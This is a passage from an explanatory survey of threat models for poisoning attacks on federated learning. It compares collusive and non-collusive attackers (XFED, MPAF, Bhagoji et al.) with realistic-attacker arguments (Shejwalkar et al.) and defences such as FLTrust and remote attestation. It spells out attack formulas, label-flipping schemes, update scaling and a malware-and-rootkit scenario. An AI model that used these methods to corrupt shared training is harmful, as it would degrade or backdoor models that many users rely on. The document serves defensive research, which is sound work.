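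Some servers reject updates of unusual length instead of shortening them. SignGuard, a defence that *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) uses for comparison, divides each update's length by the median length and drops the client if the ratio is too high or too low. Attackers who don't know the threshold lose nothing by sending an update that is far too long if the server only shortens it, but they lose all their influence for the round if the server rejects their updates. Against a server that rejects updates by length, they therefore do better to stay close to the length of their own honestly trained updates.

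### Cryptographic proofs and checks on the device

A client can also prove that it followed part of the protocol. In the scheme by Cai and colleagues, each client encrypts its local model and proves that the ciphertext and the client's share of the decryption key comply with the protocol. The scheme uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the server that a statement about hidden numbers is true without revealing them. This deals with clients who sabotage decryption, while keeping each model private.

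Correct encryption doesn't establish that the hidden model came from honest training. Cai and colleagues assume that malicious clients can submit random or carefully crafted parameters, which can also be encrypted correctly. To judge the models, the server needs its own clean dataset and a robust aggregation rule. The proofs in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* let clients or outside auditors confirm that the server carried out the prescribed aggregation, but clients can still craft their weights.

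Checking the device comes closer to checking the training itself. In remote attestation, a device gives a distant server evidence about the software it is running. Google's 2019 system used Android's built-in attestation. *Project Florida* (2023), a platform for running federated learning on many kinds of device, requires each device to present a certificate describing its hardware, software and configuration before joining a task. A trusted third party verifies the certificate, and the platform supports Google's and Huawei's integrity services. Such a certificate makes it harder to join with a modified phone, but it describes the device before training begins and gives little evidence of what happens to the update afterwards.

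*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) proposes to also monitor the training session. It adds code to the training program that records the order of the steps and the use of critical variables. It also makes the learning rate, batch size and loaded dataset read-only before training starts. The server checks each client's report and aggregates only the updates whose reports pass. This is feasible because training repeats the same few steps, which makes a normal session predictable. If the monitoring works, it prevents most of the manipulations listed above, including reversing the loss, adding training passes and making up a vector.

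Trusted hardware could protect the monitor from the device's owner by running it in a part of the processor that the operating system can't alter, but the owner would still choose the monitor's inputs.

### What a check on the device can't tell about the data

Making a dataset read-only keeps it the same after the program loads it, but doesn't show whether the data was correct to begin with. Ranjan and colleagues' attackers change their labels before training. An unmodified program on a certified device would load those labels, train on them correctly and produce a report with nothing wrong in it, so the attack would pass every device check described here.

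Better engineering won't remove this limit, because the relevant facts lie outside the device, such as whether a picture shows a T-shirt or whether a patient had the disease. A phone user can type nonsense into a genuine keyboard app. The server could catch some bad data by inspecting the examples, but federated learning exists so that it doesn't have to see them. Organisations can inspect their own records, and Shejwalkar and colleagues expect them to find and remove unusually large amounts of poisoned data. That helps when an outsider has tampered with a hospital's records, but not when the hospital is the attacker.

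Device checks thus help by limiting an attacker with full control to data poisoning. Eslami Abyane and colleagues compared attacks and faults in 496 configurations, running each ten times, and found model poisoning more effective than data poisoning.

### The objection that full control is too much

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that few attackers have the control that this position assumes. To write an update directly, an attacker must break into the device, for instance by getting around Android's security. In their view, seeing the global model requires the same access. In production systems, the model that an app uses for its predictions is not the one in training, so an attacker can't learn about the model in training by querying the app. Someone who can only alter data therefore has neither full control nor a view of the global model.

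How strong this objection is depends on the attacker. It is strong for a criminal using other people's phones, who must break into each one separately. It is weaker for a phone's owner, who already has the device, though attestation may still be an obstacle. A hospital that trains on its own servers has nothing to break into. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that model poisoning is unlikely among such organisations because contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software. Maintenance keeps outsiders out and contracts discourage cheating, but a member that decides to cheat still controls its own training. It is therefore fair to assume that a malicious organisation without attested training could have full control, even if few organisations would abuse it.

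Mármol Campos and colleagues mention that an attacker could intercept an update on its way to the server and alter it without controlling the device. Encrypted and authenticated connections should prevent this. An attacker who managed it might also be able to read honest updates, so such an attacker fits the first position better than the second.

Ranjan and colleagues' threat model lets attackers disguise an update after training, but no attacker in their experiments does so. All the attackers swap two labels and then train normally, which doesn't require full control of training. The detection algorithms look for clients whose updates are suspiciously alike, and Ranjan and colleagues say the algorithms are so far limited to label flipping. Success against label flippers is therefore evidence about attackers who can alter only data, not about attackers with full control.

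### Different meanings of "partial knowledge"

Most papers call the limited view in this position partial knowledge, but they differ on whether attackers share their updates with each other and whether attackers know the aggregation rule.

Mármol Campos and colleagues assume that colluders can share their local updates with each other but can't see honest clients' updates and don't know the aggregation rule. They call this "whitebox" knowledge, although in Shejwalkar and colleagues' scheme, which they cite, the word means only that the attacker can see the global model.

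By pooling their own updates, Mármol Campos and colleagues' colluders can estimate what honest updates look like without seeing any, whereas the attackers in the previous section's tests of PoCQ saw every honest update. Shome and Eiers describe LIE as using statistics of the honest updates to find a plausible range for a malicious one. Mármol Campos and colleagues' attackers use the mean and standard deviation of their own updates, as in the original version from *A Little Is Enough*. If three compromised clients train honestly and get 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, they can estimate a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and all send 0.35, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. An experiment labelled "LIE" may therefore assume that attackers know statistics of the honest updates, or that they know only their own updates.

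Mimic, one of Mármol Campos and colleagues' attacks, doesn't fit their own threat model. All the attackers copy the update of one honest client whose updates vary a lot, which biases the average towards that client. To do this, they have to see that client's update, which the threat model doesn't allow. They could stay within the threat model by having one compromised client train honestly and copying that client instead, but they could no longer choose which client to copy.

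*Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies colluders who want to learn whether a particular record is in an honest client's training data. The attackers give the record a wrong label and send an update trained on it. If an honest client holds the same record with the right label, its training counteracts the wrong label, and the global model soon classifies the record correctly again. To avoid detection, the attackers mix in an update from correctly labelled data and keep the angle between their update and any honest one no wider than the widest angle between two honest updates. Attackers with full knowledge can measure those angles directly, while those with partial knowledge have only the updates of the clients they control. The attackers don't know the aggregation rule in either case, so "full knowledge" here covers less than it does for Blanchard and colleagues.

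| Source | Label for the limited view | Attackers' own updates | Aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* | Partial knowledge | One attacker sees them all | A separate question, tested both ways |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | Partial knowledge | Colluders may exchange them | Known |
| *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* | Partial knowledge, if the attacker also knows the number of honest clients | Sharing not part of the definition | Not part of the definition |
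| Mármol Campos and colleagues | Whitebox | Colluders may exchange them | Unknown |
| Mo and colleagues | Partial knowledge | Attacker uses them all | Unknown, even with full knowledge |
| Ranjan and colleagues | None | Not specified | Not specified |

In *PDLRecover* (2025), a method for repairing models after an attack, the partial-knowledge attacker knows the global model, the loss function, and the malicious clients' data and updates. The full-knowledge attacker also knows the aggregation rule and sees honest clients' updates. Comparing the two settings therefore wouldn't show how much of any difference in results came from seeing honest updates.

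Colluders who know the server's aggregation rule can test an attack before sending it. If the rule is Krum, for example, they can train honestly on their own devices, treat the results as stand-ins for honest clients' updates, and search for a malicious update that Krum would select. Colluders who don't know the rule have to guess one and design their attack for it. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* reports that attacks built for one rule can also work against others, with varying success.

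### Why "at least two" is a definition

The only reason Ranjan and colleagues give for their fourth assumption is "to realize collusion case". A paper about collusion has to assume at least two attackers, because one attacker has nobody to collude with. This doesn't show that two attackers can do damage, or that one can't.

Their experiments don't fill the gap. The attack success rates they report start at five attackers (10% of 50 clients), and at that level the model trained with plain averaging misclassified none of the targeted MNIST images of handwritten digits. Among the other papers in this section, *FedPoisonTTP* is about a single adversarial client, and Mo and colleagues include a test with one malicious client in groups of 8 to 30.

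The number of attackers matters for the defence because Ranjan and colleagues look for attackers by their resemblance to each other. They concede that their algorithms may miss an adversary who has no partner. The fourth assumption therefore specifies when their method can work. A server operator can't check whether a given system meets this assumption, because that would require knowing how many attackers there are.

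Having two colluders can also matter to the attackers, because measuring the spread or angle between updates takes at least two updates. One compromised client could produce both by splitting its data in half and training on each half separately, but it would learn only about its own data. One person with two phones also satisfies the assumption, because it concerns the number of devices, not people.

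## Third position: assume attackers who do not communicate

Two phones controlled by one person need not exchange anything during training, and Mouri and colleagues argue that attackers need no such contact at all. They say that coordinating many devices takes substantial resources and is easy to notice, and that compromised clients can do serious damage by working separately towards the same goal. They built an attack called XFED to show this.

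### The case against coordination

Mouri and colleagues start from earlier work in which a successful attack typically needed about 20% of clients, or 200,000 devices in a system with a million phones. In the attacks they criticise, one attacker computes a harmful update and passes it to the others, so all these devices need a reliable link to each other or to a command server. Firewalls may detect the traffic, and phones are hard to synchronise because they join and leave unpredictably. Taking down the command server also stops the whole attack, whereas removing malware from a phone that operates independently stops only that phone.

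Communicating does take extra work, but the figure of 200,000 overstates how much. Only the devices that the server selects for a round need the shared update. If the server samples 1% of the million phones, about 2,000 of the attacker's phones take part, and each needs one extra download about as large as the model it has just received. Infecting 200,000 phones probably takes more effort than this, and attackers who don't communicate have to do that too.

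For hospitals and companies, Mouri and colleagues argue that breaching several well-monitored networks is so difficult that collusion isn't a realistic threat. But attackers who don't communicate need just as many breaches, so the argument applies equally to XFED. Most of the experiments nevertheless simulate cross-silo systems in which 20% of the clients are compromised. The argument also doesn't cover organisations that choose to cheat, which can coordinate by telephone.

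### Malware that carries its own instructions

Mouri and colleagues illustrate their position with a hypothetical attack on a system like Google's Gboard. The attacker spreads malware through unpatched security flaws, malicious apps or tampered software updates. The malware checks each phone for signs of federated learning, such as certain installed packages or a known training schedule. It then uses a rootkit, which gives it hidden control of the device, to intercept the training program and change the update before the phone sends it. It computes the change from the phone's own data, the local model and the global model, without contacting any other device.

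Attackers who do not communicate have been compared to three real pieces of malware, Triada, Stuxnet and Joker. These are good evidence that malicious software can stay hidden on a device, but weaker evidence that it can work without outside contact. Joker, for example, steals data, which it has to send somewhere.

An attacker who cuts contact with the malware can't fix a bug in it, call off the attack, or send new instructions if the operator changes the aggregation rule. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* distinguishes static attacks, whose settings stay fixed, from dynamic ones, which adapt as training progresses. Malware without outside contact can still adapt, but only to what it observes on its own phone.

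### Testing the definition

Under the formula in the first section, an attack is non-collusive if no two compromised clients have learned anything in common since the round began. The current global model has to be an exception, because otherwise XFED would not qualify. Mouri and colleagues also give a verbal definition, under which a compromised client may not share information "explicitly or implicitly" with other compromised clients or a command server while generating its update.

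Even with the exception for the global model, the formula and the verbal definition sometimes give different answers. Suppose a command server tells one phone to raise a parameter by 0.3 and another to raise it by 0.5. The phones have learned nothing in common, so the attack is non-collusive under the formula, but the verbal definition counts it as collusive because a command server is involved. If two phones instead hold identical data and run the same deterministic training program, they compute the same honest update without any contact. Their new knowledge overlaps, so the formula classifies them as colluding.

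The formula also does not cover attackers who pool their updates after each round and stop communicating before the next one begins. By then, the pooled information is part of each attacker's prior knowledge. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* would call this cross-update collusion.

A better test would be based on where the attackers' information came from. An attack would be non-collusive if, after training begins, no attacker receives anything from another attacker or from a server an attacker runs.

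This test would still leave out the code and the goal that attackers fix in advance, which can be enough to coordinate them completely. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, describe an attack in which fake clients drag the global model towards an inaccurate "base model" that the attacker has chosen. As *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) explains, the base model is randomly initialised, and each fake client sends

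$$\lambda\,(\theta' - \theta^t)$$

where $\theta'$ is the base model, $\theta^t$ is the current global model and $\lambda$ is a factor that enlarges the update. If a parameter is 5.0 in the base model and 1.0 in the global model, and $\lambda$ is 10, every fake client sends +40.

In each round, the fake clients all send the same update, but each can compute it alone from the global model and a base model installed beforehand. An attack like this can therefore count as non-collusive under Mouri and colleagues' definition.

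In *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025), compromised clients steer the global model towards a "Trojaned" model that the attacker has sent them, which behaves normally until an input contains a hidden trigger. The clients can count as non-collusive if the attacker sends this model before training, but they are colluding if the attacker sends it during a round, even though their updates could be identical. The definition therefore separates attackers by how they communicate, and a server that sees only their updates may be unable to tell the difference.

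### How XFED limits each attacker's deviation

Each XFED attacker first trains honestly, then moves the result a distance $\mu$ in a harmful direction. If $\mu$ is too small, the attack does little, and if it is too large, the server may reject the update. Colluders can estimate how much honest updates normally vary by comparing the ones they trained themselves. An isolated client has only one honest update, so XFED estimates this variation from past global models.

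For each parameter, the attacker lists the changes between successive global models, by default over the last eight rounds. It takes the median change, $\text{med}$, and the median absolute deviation, $\text{mad}$, which is the median distance of the changes from $\text{med}$. The attacker then sets

$$\mu = \lVert \text{med} + \lambda \cdot \text{mad} \rVert$$

where $\text{med}$ and $\text{mad}$ are vectors with one entry per parameter, and $\lambda$ (unrelated to the λ in MPAF) controls how aggressive the attack is. Medians are useful here because a few unusual rounds, such as those early in training, barely affect them.

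Mouri and colleagues use $\lambda = 4$, below a ceiling of 5.19 that they take from a standard outlier test. The test flags values more than 3.5 standard deviations from the median, and in a normal distribution one standard deviation is about 1.48 times $\text{mad}$.

In the more damaging of XFED's two versions, the attacker moves its honest result $\phi$ directly towards zero:

$$\phi_{\text{malicious}} = \phi - \mu\,\frac{\phi}{\lVert \phi \rVert}$$

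Suppose a model has one parameter, currently at 1.0, and its last five changes were 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07. The median is 0.05 and the median absolute deviation is 0.01, so $\mu$ is 0.05 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.09. If honest training moves the parameter to 1.06, the attacker subtracts $\mu$ and sends 0.97, which is 0.03 below the current value instead of 0.06 above it.

When the model has more than one parameter, the attack's effect depends on what $\phi$ stands for. In Mouri and colleagues' equations, $\phi$ is the whole local model, so the attack shrinks every parameter by the same proportion. But Mouri and colleagues also describe the attack as pushing the global model "backwards" so that it unlearns, which fits better if $\phi$ is only the change made in training.

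On the first reading, all attackers push in nearly the same direction because their local models start from the same global model. On the second reading, they do so if their data are similar. Attackers who have seen the same global models also choose the same $\mu$. The server's broadcasts therefore provide much of the coordination that would otherwise require a command server.

#### How good the estimate is

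The method assumes that, late in training, honest local models are about as far apart as successive global models, which may not hold. If half the clients change a parameter by +0.1 and the other half by −0.1, the average doesn't change, although the two groups are 0.2 apart. The attacker would then underestimate normal variation and attack more cautiously than necessary.

The estimate worked well enough in practice. Mouri and colleagues tested XFED on MNIST against FLAME, a defence that discards updates unusually far from the global model. The attack lowered accuracy by 79.24 points with $\lambda = 4$, compared with 34.21 points with $\lambda = 0$ and 2.39 with $\lambda = 100$. The results changed little for values between 2 and 10, so attackers don't need to choose $\lambda$ precisely.

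In the same test, the reported loss of accuracy under plain averaging was 81.43 points with $\lambda = 4$ but only 10 with $\lambda = 100$. Plain averaging rejects nothing, so a much larger deviation should do at least as much harm. Random guessing among ten digits gives an accuracy of 10%, so the reported 10 may be the remaining accuracy instead of the loss.

#### Phones may not see enough global models

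XFED needs global models from consecutive rounds. In cross-silo learning, clients take part in nearly every round, so they receive these models automatically. Mouri and colleagues describe a server that sends the model to all clients every round, but a cross-device server usually sends it only to the clients it selects.

In one cross-device experiment, the server samples 1% of 10,000 clients in each of 500 rounds, so a client takes part about five times on average, with gaps of around 100 rounds. A client that receives the model only when selected will rarely see two consecutive versions. If it compares versions 100 rounds apart, it will probably overestimate how much the model normally changes per round.

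*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* calls this limited view "stale whitebox" access, and says cross-device attackers can see the current model if they control a large pool of devices likely to be selected. But those devices would have to collude by sharing what they receive. XFED's assumptions therefore fit organisations better than the phones in its malware scenario.

### What the experiments found

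Mouri and colleagues tested XFED on six datasets: four of images, one of shopping records and one of readings from phone motion sensors. In these tests, 20% of clients were malicious, except when the number of attackers was being varied. They compared XFED with six other attacks and measured the loss of accuracy over the last tenth of training. In the four collusive attacks (Fang, LIE, Min-Max and Min-Sum), the attackers had access to the updates of all compromised clients. Min-Sum is like Min-Max but limits the sum of squared distances to honest updates instead of the largest distance.

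The table gives the loss in percentage points for the more damaging version of XFED and for the best rival attack. The MNIST system has 100 clients, all of which take part in every round. The EMNIST system, which recognises handwritten letters and digits, has 50,000 clients, and the server samples 1% of them per round.

| Server's method | XFED, MNIST | Best rival, MNIST | XFED, EMNIST | Best rival, EMNIST |
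|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 81.43 | 85.22 (Fang) | 60.93 | 70.02 (MPAF) |
| Median | 12.21 | 14.31 (Fang) | 14.35 | 15.29 (Min-Sum) |
| Trimmed mean | 15.19 | 21.27 (Fang) | 21.11 | 23.48 (Min-Max) |
| Multi-Krum | 12.50 | 11.91 (Fang) | 15.56 | 22.64 (Fang) |
| Clipped clustering | 80.10 | 23.57 (Min-Max) | 65.63 | 52.41 (Min-Max) |
| SignGuard | 81.18 | 25.21 (Min-Max) | 64.52 | 49.66 (Min-Max) |
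| FreqFed | 80.87 | 35.18 (Min-Max) | 66.30 | 62.45 (Min-Max) |
| FLAME | 79.24 | 34.07 (Min-Max) | 68.00 | 68.00 (Min-Max) |
| FoolsGold | 36.11 | 4.48 (Min-Sum) | 10.10 | 9.82 (MPAF) |
| FLTrust | 7.35 | 8.25 (Min-Max) | 1.81 | 6.86 (Min-Sum) |

Attackers who don't communicate can do a lot of damage. On MNIST, the loss ranges from 7.35 to 81.18 points when the server uses an aggregation rule other than plain averaging. Clipped clustering, SignGuard, FreqFed and FLAME, which try to filter out suspicious updates, give almost no protection. Mouri and colleagues explain that a filter that accepts an XFED update lets all of it through, while the median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately and remove some of the harmful values.

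The results don't support the paper's broader claim that XFED outperforms all the other attacks "in almost all cases". XFED comes first against six of the ten methods on MNIST, and against four on EMNIST, with one tie. The paper acknowledges that the Fang attack sometimes does better against Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and says this is because the attack is tailored to those rules. But on MNIST the Fang attack also beats XFED against plain averaging and the median, and it leads by six points against the trimmed mean.

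Some of the figures for rival attacks also look unreliable. Mouri and colleagues ran the attacks on Fashion-MNIST with two neural networks. For Fang, Min-Max and LIE against the first four methods in the table, 11 of the 12 losses are the same to two decimal places on both networks, while XFED's losses differ. Separate training runs would almost never agree so closely, so one network's results may have been copied to the other.

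Their explanation for the differences between cross-silo and cross-device results is also doubtful. They suggest that random sampling leaves some rounds with few or no attackers. But when the server samples 100 clients from a population that is 20% malicious, it selects about 20 attackers on average, and the chance of selecting none is about one in five billion.

Clients had similar data by default, except in the motion-sensor test. Similar data help isolated attackers because their own data are then a good guide to everyone else's. In the motion-sensor test, each client was a real person, and XFED led Min-Max against FLAME by only 56.24 to 55.04. That test also used a much simpler model, so uneven data may not explain the smaller gap. XFED remained effective when Mouri and colleagues deliberately made the data more uneven on MNIST and the shopping records.

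#### A trusted dataset on the server

FLTrust limits XFED best in both columns of the table. The server keeps a small, clean dataset, uses it to compute its own update each round, and gives more weight to clients whose updates agree with the server's. In these experiments, the dataset had 100 examples drawn from the training data.

The server's dataset must resemble the clients' data. When 90% of the server's shopping records came from one class, accuracy without an attack was 60.22%, compared with 73.91% for a more balanced set. XFED's damage also rose, from 8.83 to 17.11 points.

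Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust where such a dataset is available, but say it violates the principle that the server stores no client data. A server could avoid this by collecting examples elsewhere, but they would have to match client data it can't see, so FLTrust might work less well than in an experiment that samples directly from the training data.

#### The comparison does not isolate communication

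XFED differs from competing attacks both in whether attackers communicate and in how it chooses the direction and size of its deviation. The lack of communication can't explain why XFED beats Min-Max when it does, because colluders could also run XFED and ignore each other. To measure what communication adds, one would have to run XFED twice, once as designed and once with attackers pooling their honest updates to choose $\mu$ and the direction.

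### Attackers with no partner at all

The idea that an attacker can succeed without collusion is older than XFED. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) assumes "exactly one non-colluding, malicious agent" that can't see other clients' updates. In its main example, the attacker wants the global model to classify one picture of a sandal as a sneaker while otherwise working normally.

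All ten clients take part in every round. The attacker trains on the false label and multiplies the resulting change by ten, because averaging will divide it by ten. After three rounds, the global model assigned high confidence to the wrong answer and still had good accuracy on other images.

The server could easily spot this update, since a model built from it did badly on ordinary images. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore developed a version that alternates between training for the false label and making the update look like an honest client's. For the second step, the attacker trains on correctly labelled data and keeps its update close to the other clients' average from the previous round, which it works out from past global models. Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. Against median aggregation, a simpler version caused the misclassification with about 90% confidence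 in 11 of 14 rounds, without enlarging the update.

Past global models also helped the attacker predict what the other clients would do. In the third round, the stealthier attack produced the wrong answer with 34% confidence when the attacker ignored the other clients, and 89% when it assumed they would repeat their previous combined update.

These results show that one client can be enough for a very narrow goal. They are less informative about XFED's goal of lowering accuracy on most inputs. The attacker also made up a tenth of the system, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes that a single client can have an enormous effect among a few organisations but may be insignificant among millions of phones.

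Several isolated attackers also couldn't use the method without changes. If five of the ten clients each multiplied their change by ten, the combined effect would be about five times what each intended. Attackers can prevent this if they know in advance how many of them will take part, but random sampling makes that number vary. XFED avoids the problem because $\mu$ doesn't depend on how many other attackers there are.

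In *FedPoisonTTP*, where models keep adapting during use, the single attacker also relies on past global models. It predicts the next global model by averaging past changes and subtracting its own estimated contribution, then corrects its method when the real model arrives. It uses these predictions to design poisoned examples that will still do harm after the server combines the updates.

The main experiments in *FedPoisonTTP* have five malicious clients out of ten, each of which poisons half its data. With plain averaging and one common adaptation method, honest clients' accuracy fell from 81.19% to 77.95% on a ten-class image dataset and from 68.13% to 55.15% on a hundred-class one. *FedPoisonTTP* concludes that even one compromised client causes a noticeable drop, but the figures it quotes alongside that claim, including a fall to 51.13% on the hundred-class dataset, are for an increasing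 number of attackers.

Having five attackers who don't communicate also undermines the prediction method, because each one estimates what the other nine clients will send, and four of those are attackers too. XFED has a similar problem because it estimates normal behaviour from the global models, which a successful attack changes. Its medians reduce the effect if only a few rounds are unusual, but not if the attack distorts most of them.

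### Whether XFED was the first non-collusive attack

Mouri and colleagues describe their work as the first to investigate non-collusive model poisoning, and elsewhere as the first to do so against Byzantine-robust rules. Neither claim holds as worded, because Bhagoji and colleagues had already studied model poisoning by an attacker they explicitly called non-colluding and tested it against two Byzantine-robust rules, Krum and the median. A single attacker also satisfies XFED's formula automatically, since there is no second attacker to compare it with.

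*When Clients Are Orchestrated* describes current defences as designed for a "single, non-colluding attacker". That is an overstatement, because Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum to withstand colluders.

The claim is more plausible if it covers only groups of attackers, but MPAF still counts against it. In Cao and Gong's attack, many clients worked towards one goal, and each could compute its update without contacting the others. Mouri and colleagues treat MPAF separately because it uses fake clients, which a server may detect when it verifies participants. That difference concerns how the attacker obtains clients, not whether the clients communicate.

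XFED appears to be new in a narrower sense. It combines a formal definition of non-collusion with an attack in which many compromised clients each train honestly, then decide separately how far to deviate from the result.

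## Fourth position: assume only the attackers a deployed system is likely to face

Most of XFED's experiments compromise 20% of the clients, which would be 200,000 phones in a service with a million. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that no realistic attacker controls so many. They say a threat model should start from the system's size and the cost of attacking it, and that studies that start from the worst case reach conclusions that don't apply to deployed systems. They concluded in 2021 that even plain averaging is "highly robust" in production, and that a simple limit on the length of updates protects about as well as more elaborate rules. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, so they had inside knowledge of production systems, but their employer also had an interest in the result.

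Their claim covers only untargeted attacks, which lower the model's overall accuracy. It therefore excludes the attack by Bhagoji and colleagues, in which one client made the model misclassify a single picture.

### Two realistic attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues classify attackers by whether the attacker corrupts the data or changes the update directly, whether it can see the global model, and whether it prepares the attack once before training or adapts as training goes on. The researchers keep two of the eight possible combinations.

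This position excludes attackers who change updates without seeing the global model, because anyone who has broken into a device far enough to change its updates can see the model too. It assumes that an attacker who can see the model will use the strongest method available, which is to change updates and keep adapting. It also excludes attackers who adapt their data without seeing the model, since they have nothing to adapt to.

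That leaves two kinds of attacker. The data poisoner never sees the global model and corrupts the data once. The model poisoner sees the global model whenever the server selects one of its clients, and adapts each time. Ruling out the others assumes that attackers always choose the strongest method. An attacker who worries about detection might choose to corrupt only data even when it can see the model, as the attacker in *FedPoisonTTP* does.

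The limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose differ greatly from those in earlier research on untargeted attacks:

| | Realistic, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues | Earlier research |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in the system | 1,000 to 10 billion devices, or 2 to 100 organisations | 50 to 100 |
| Clients selected per round | A small fraction of devices, or every organisation | All |
| Share of clients compromised | At most 0.1% for data poisoning, 0.01% for model poisoning | 20% to 50% |
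| Bad data per compromised client | Up to 100 times an average client's data | About as much as an average client's data |

The attacker in the last row is more capable than those in earlier research. The server can't see how much data a client holds, so a data poisoner can add as many poisoned examples as the phone can process in a round.

### From percentages to devices

Some earlier attacks assume that 25% of clients are compromised. Shejwalkar and colleagues calculate that for Gboard, which has about a billion installations, such an attacker would control 250 million phones. At their estimate of $25 per phone, buying them would cost $6.25 billion. An attacker could instead rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade Android's malware checks, and might have to pay engineers to keep the malicious code working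 as the app changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that someone with this much access to phones could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the company that makes the app could reach a large share of clients more easily, but would probably also control the server, which these threat models assume is honest.

These costs limit how many devices an attacker can control, but the same number of devices can be a tiny share of one system and a large share of another.

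| Clients in the system | 0.01% | 0.1% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hospitals | Less than one | Less than one | 2 |
| 10,000 devices | 1 | 10 | 2,000 |
| 1 million devices | 100 | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 billion devices | 100,000 | 1 million | 200 million |

At $25 each, 100,000 phones cost $2.5 million. They would make up 0.01% of a service with a billion phones, but if an attacker added them to a service with a million users, they would make up about 9% of its clients. A limit of 0.01% may therefore be reasonable for Gboard and much too low for a smaller service. Setting a budget and working out the percentage for each system would be more consistent with the cost argument.

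Shejwalkar and colleagues based their limits on two overviews of production systems and on discussions among experts at a Google workshop, not on counts of compromised phones. Records of real attacks would be a better basis, but a lack of reported attacks would not show that attacks are rare. As they argue, a company may not notice a loss of a few points of accuracy. It would notice an attack that ruined the model, so a lack of reports would be stronger evidence that crude attacks are rare than that careful ones are.

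### The attacks they built

Attacks at these low percentages could fail only because they are badly designed, so Shejwalkar and colleagues developed stronger ones. Their data poisoning attacks give training examples false labels. One attack uses a fixed swap. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, class 0 becomes 9, class 1 becomes 8, and so on. The other trains a stand-in for the global model and gives each example the label to which the stand-in assigns the lowest probability.

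The attackers also choose how much mislabelled data to use. Using more produces a longer and more harmful update, which works well against plain averaging. But Multi-Krum discards most of these updates once a client's mislabelled data even slightly exceeds an average client's total data, so attackers use modest amounts against it.

The model poisoning attack runs training backwards, so that each step increases the model's errors. The attacker shortens the resulting update to the average length of the honest updates it can compute from its own clients' data. It then multiplies the update by a range of factors, simulates the server's aggregation rule for each one, and sends the version that moves the result furthest. Against plain averaging, the attacker can skip this search and multiply the update by a huge factor such as 10²⁰.

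Shejwalkar and colleagues tested these attacks on three simulated systems. One had 34,000 clients with images of handwritten characters (FEMNIST), one had 1,000 clients with CIFAR-10 photographs, and one had 5,000 clients with shopping records (Purchase). The server selected 50 clients per round for FEMNIST and 25 for the others. The introduction to their paper gives these accuracies, in per cent, for plain averaging:

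| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The paper's FEMNIST figures are inconsistent. In this table, data poisoning lowers accuracy by 2 points and model poisoning by 10, but the results section gives about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning. The larger losses are also hard to reconcile with the claim that plain averaging is highly robust. Model poisoning on Purchase lowers accuracy by 9 points, and elsewhere Shejwalkar and colleagues call a smaller fall, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, significant for a company because a competitor could benefit from it.

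### Why plain averaging looks safer than it is

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute these results to how the server samples clients. When few clients are compromised, most rounds contain no attacker. On FEMNIST, the server selects 50 clients in each of 500 rounds, or 25,000 selections in total. If 0.01% of those selections are attackers, an attacker takes part only two or three times during training.

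A production server may select many more clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves mention up to 5,000 per round, and with that many, 0.01% amounts to one attacker every two rounds on average. Selecting more honest clients doesn't dilute the attack, because under plain averaging the attacker can make its update as large as it likes. In their tests with plain averaging, model poisoning did more damage when the server selected more clients per round because, they explain, a single selected attacker "prevents any further learning".

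Their measure of damage also makes plain averaging look better. They compare the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, with and without an attack. If one selected attacker stops all further learning, the highest accuracy under attack is probably whatever the model reached before that attacker first appeared. On FEMNIST, an attacker appears about once every 200 rounds, so the model often has time to learn a good deal first. The final model's accuracy could be much lower than the reported figure.

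Cao and Gong similarly object that an attacker selected by chance near the end of training can ruin the finished model, and they argue that security depends on such worst cases, however unlikely. An operator could reduce this risk by saving earlier versions and returning to the best one, if it has suitable data for testing them. Saving versions would help much less with 5,000 clients per round, because an attacker would usually be selected within the first few rounds, before there was a good version to save.

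### Simple defences at low percentages

The evidence for simple defences is better. When the server limited the length of updates, or used Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that attacks within the limits they considered realistic reduced accuracy by at most one point on all three datasets. With 1% of clients compromised, the loss was still below one point in most settings. They also trained for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised to test whether the effects of slow poisoning would accumulate. Accuracy was unaffected with Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than five points with the length limit.

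These results should carry over to rounds with thousands of clients better than the results for plain averaging do. If no update can exceed a fixed length, each attacker has less influence in a larger round, so the attack's effect depends mainly on the share of attackers in the round rather than on whether the round includes any.

A length limit also takes little computation. For 5,000 clients, it needs only 5,000 measurements, while Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, which takes about 12.5 million comparisons. Rules that take more computation weren't always better at higher percentages of compromised clients. With 10% of FEMNIST clients compromised, attacks did more damage under the trimmed mean than under the length limit.

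As another simple defence against data poisoning, Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend capping how much data each client may train on. Data poisoners can't remove the cap because they don't control the training program, but model poisoners can ignore it.

### Attackers who create their own clients

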